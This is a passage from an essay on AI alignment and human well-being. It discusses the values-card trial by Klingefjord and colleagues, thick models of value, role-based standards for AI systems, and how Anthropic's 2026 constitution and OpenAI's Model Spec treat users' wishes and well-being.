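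Such interviews could separate what Ana values in playing from the other things she considers, which her payments did not do. If an interviewer asked what she attends to when she decides whether to practise, she might mention the sound of a slow passage and the price of lessons, but only the sound would go on her card. The interviews would help less with conditions, because a context specifies when a value should guide the system's answers, but not whether playing is still good for Ana after she has stopped caring about music. Her card would stay in the graph until somebody interviewed her again.

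Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions, about a Christian girl considering an abortion, a boy who would not do his homework, or the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Half finished within 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a values card. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 links. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and the same share thought their value had a fair place in the graph after seeing one neighbouring value that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise.

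The researchers also tested whether values held by people with relevant experience rank higher. In 60 interviews, participants said they had had an abortion or considered one. The most common value in these interviews, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more participants' judgements were added, but fell slightly in a direct count of votes. This is encouraging, but it concerns one value on one question, and that value came up in only 22% of the 60 interviews.

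The trial shows that people can use the method and mostly like it. It is weaker evidence that the links reflect wisdom, because the researchers had GPT-4 write each story so that the change looked like a plausible gain. They acknowledge not knowing how much a convincing story sways people. One check would be to write a second story for each pair, with the change reversed, and see whether participants accept that one too. The graph also understates conflict among participants' values, because it leaves out conflicts that no balancing value could resolve, about 4% of cases, and the researchers ignored the links in one small cycle.

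Even accurate links would not measure well-being, because participants said what an adviser should pay attention to, which can include other people's good. A wiser value is also not necessarily better for the person asking.

When Klingefjord and two colleagues published the trial, they were still training a model on a larger graph and did not know whether users would prefer it. A year later, all three helped write *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which makes a general case for structured models of value. The paper describes work of this kind as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

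### Structured models of value

Edelman and colleagues want developers to align AI systems and the institutions around them at the same time. A social media platform treats a person's wish for meaningful connection as engagement, the company then reduces it to a count of daily users, and investors then see only quarterly revenue. An AI that serves its company perfectly can still fail the person. Edelman and colleagues think this happens partly because institutions record values in forms that lose most of their content.

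One such form is a ranking of preferences. A ranking can't easily record why a person values something, as de Font-Reaulx argued about utility functions. For example, it looks the same whether someone puts career before family out of ambition or under social pressure. The other form is plain text, such as a list of principles in a prompt. Text can express people's reasons, but a language model has to infer what the words mean and how the principles fit together.

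*Thick models of value* are meant to add the missing structure. They constrain what can count as a value, much as a grammar constrains sentences without determining what anyone says. A good model should separate people's values from other influences on their choices, represent norms that people share, and apply the reasons behind a value to new situations. The values card is one example, since it lists what someone attends to and leaves out mere means.

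The first of these requirements is less neutral than the comparison with grammar suggests. Edelman and colleagues want to separate values such as love and responsibility from tastes, fads and addictions. This distinction would keep a system from treating Ana's craving for a phone game as something she cares about. But a system that also dismissed her taste for silly films as noise would in effect follow theories that base well-being on people's values, which Heathwood criticizes for leaving out small pleasures.

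They can fairly reply that preference-based methods are not neutral either, since correcting preferences for bias or missing information requires a standard that does not come from the preferences themselves. Making these decisions openly is still better, but that does not make them uncontroversial.

### Standards for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that each system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role rather than aim at people's combined preferences. Everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards. A system with a narrow task would follow the norms for that task, and a general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. Society would then have many systems with different standards, and each system could do only limited harm.

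They give several reasons for abandoning aggregation. The preferences people report may not reflect their welfare or what is morally acceptable. Maximising everyone's combined preferences is computationally intractable, and it gives people reasons to misreport their preferences, as the 60% could in the vote on evening music. A single total also doesn't suit people's conflicting interests or their varied uses of AI.

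Roles help with some cases that were hard to handle by scoring. If Ana enrolled with an AI violin teacher and then lost interest, a good teacher might try a month of playlists and reminders. Her calendar assistant would be overstepping if it did the same unasked. We can make both judgements without deciding how much an evening of playing is worth to her.

The proposal largely avoids the need for a theory of well-being in narrow roles. A referee can apply the rules without knowing what is good for the players, and a booking system can follow an agreed rota for the practice room. But a good assistant presumably serves people's interests, so somebody has to say what those interests are. The violin teacher faces the same question if Ana's interest doesn't return, and a list theorist might tell it to keep trying for much longer than a desire theorist would.

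The proposal therefore makes part of the theory a matter of agreement. An advantage is that Ana and Ben can agree on a standard without agreeing on what well-being is, and nobody has to measure their gains on a single scale. Ana might accept the rota because she enjoys playing, and Ben because he thinks sleep is good for him whether he wants it or not.

But the agreement can only be as good as the judgements behind it. A woman who has learned to expect little from her marriage may accept a standard under which the assistant defers to her husband. Anyone who thinks her consent should not settle the matter needs a view of what is good for her that does not come from the agreement. Babies, animals and future people cannot negotiate, so whoever represents them also needs an independent view of what is good for them.

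People can also agree on wording but disagree about substance. Most people might accept that an assistant should support its users' flourishing, and still disagree about what that involves. For example, the general and Christian criteria that Skytland and colleagues compared differ on this.

### What the laboratories' documents aim at

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. OpenAI's Model Spec, revised several times since 2024, sets out how the company's models should behave. Both documents combine several targets that philosophers distinguish.

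| Target | Anthropic's constitution (2026) | OpenAI's Model Spec (as revised in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Users' wishes | Serve people's underlying goals and unstated standards as well as their literal requests | Follow instructions in a set order of authority, and interpret them by what the person intends |
| Considered endorsement | Judge whether people's reliance on Claude is healthy partly by whether they would endorse it on reflection | Do not flatter users, or steer them towards goals of the model's own |
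| Well-being | Care about people's long-term well-being, while respecting decisions that are theirs to make | Take care with users in distress, and support their ties to other people |
| A list of values | Weigh many values without a fixed ranking, including privacy, autonomy, individual well-being and the welfare of animals | Apply ranked rules and adjustable defaults, which concern conduct more than goods |

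Anthropic makes well-being a larger part of helpfulness than OpenAI does. It leaves well-being undefined and asks Claude to draw on what people already know about being a good presence in someone's life. On that basis, it treats flattery and encouraging isolation as harmful, and honesty and support for a person's growth as caring. This resembles an objective list, though Anthropic also warns against paternalism. OpenAI starts from users' and developers' instructions and addresses well-being mainly through limits and defaults. Its approach is closer to a role-based standard for an assistant that helps people pursue their own ends.

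In 2023 Anthropic supported an exercise in which members of the public proposed principles for an AI and voted on one another's proposals. Klingefjord and colleagues complain that some widely supported proposals were vague or puzzling, such as that the AI should be fun and that it should not give advice. In 2025 OpenAI had more than 1,000 people rank answers to contested questions and compared their rankings with those the Model Spec implied. It reported broad agreement and changed some passages of the Model Spec where people disagreed with it.

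OpenAI used the rankings as evidence about its standards, without handing the decision to the participants. Anthropic asks Claude to act in ways that people from many traditions could reasonably accept, but those people did not negotiate the constitution. Both companies keep the final say, so neither document is based on the kind of agreement that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in mind.

Edelman and colleagues class the Model Spec and Anthropic's earlier constitutional method as values in plain text, and their worry about interpretation also applies to the 2026 constitution. If Ana asks her assistant to cancel her lessons during a bad week, her request, what she would endorse later and her long-term well-being may all conflict with one another. A document can list all three considerations, but the trained model still has to weigh them.
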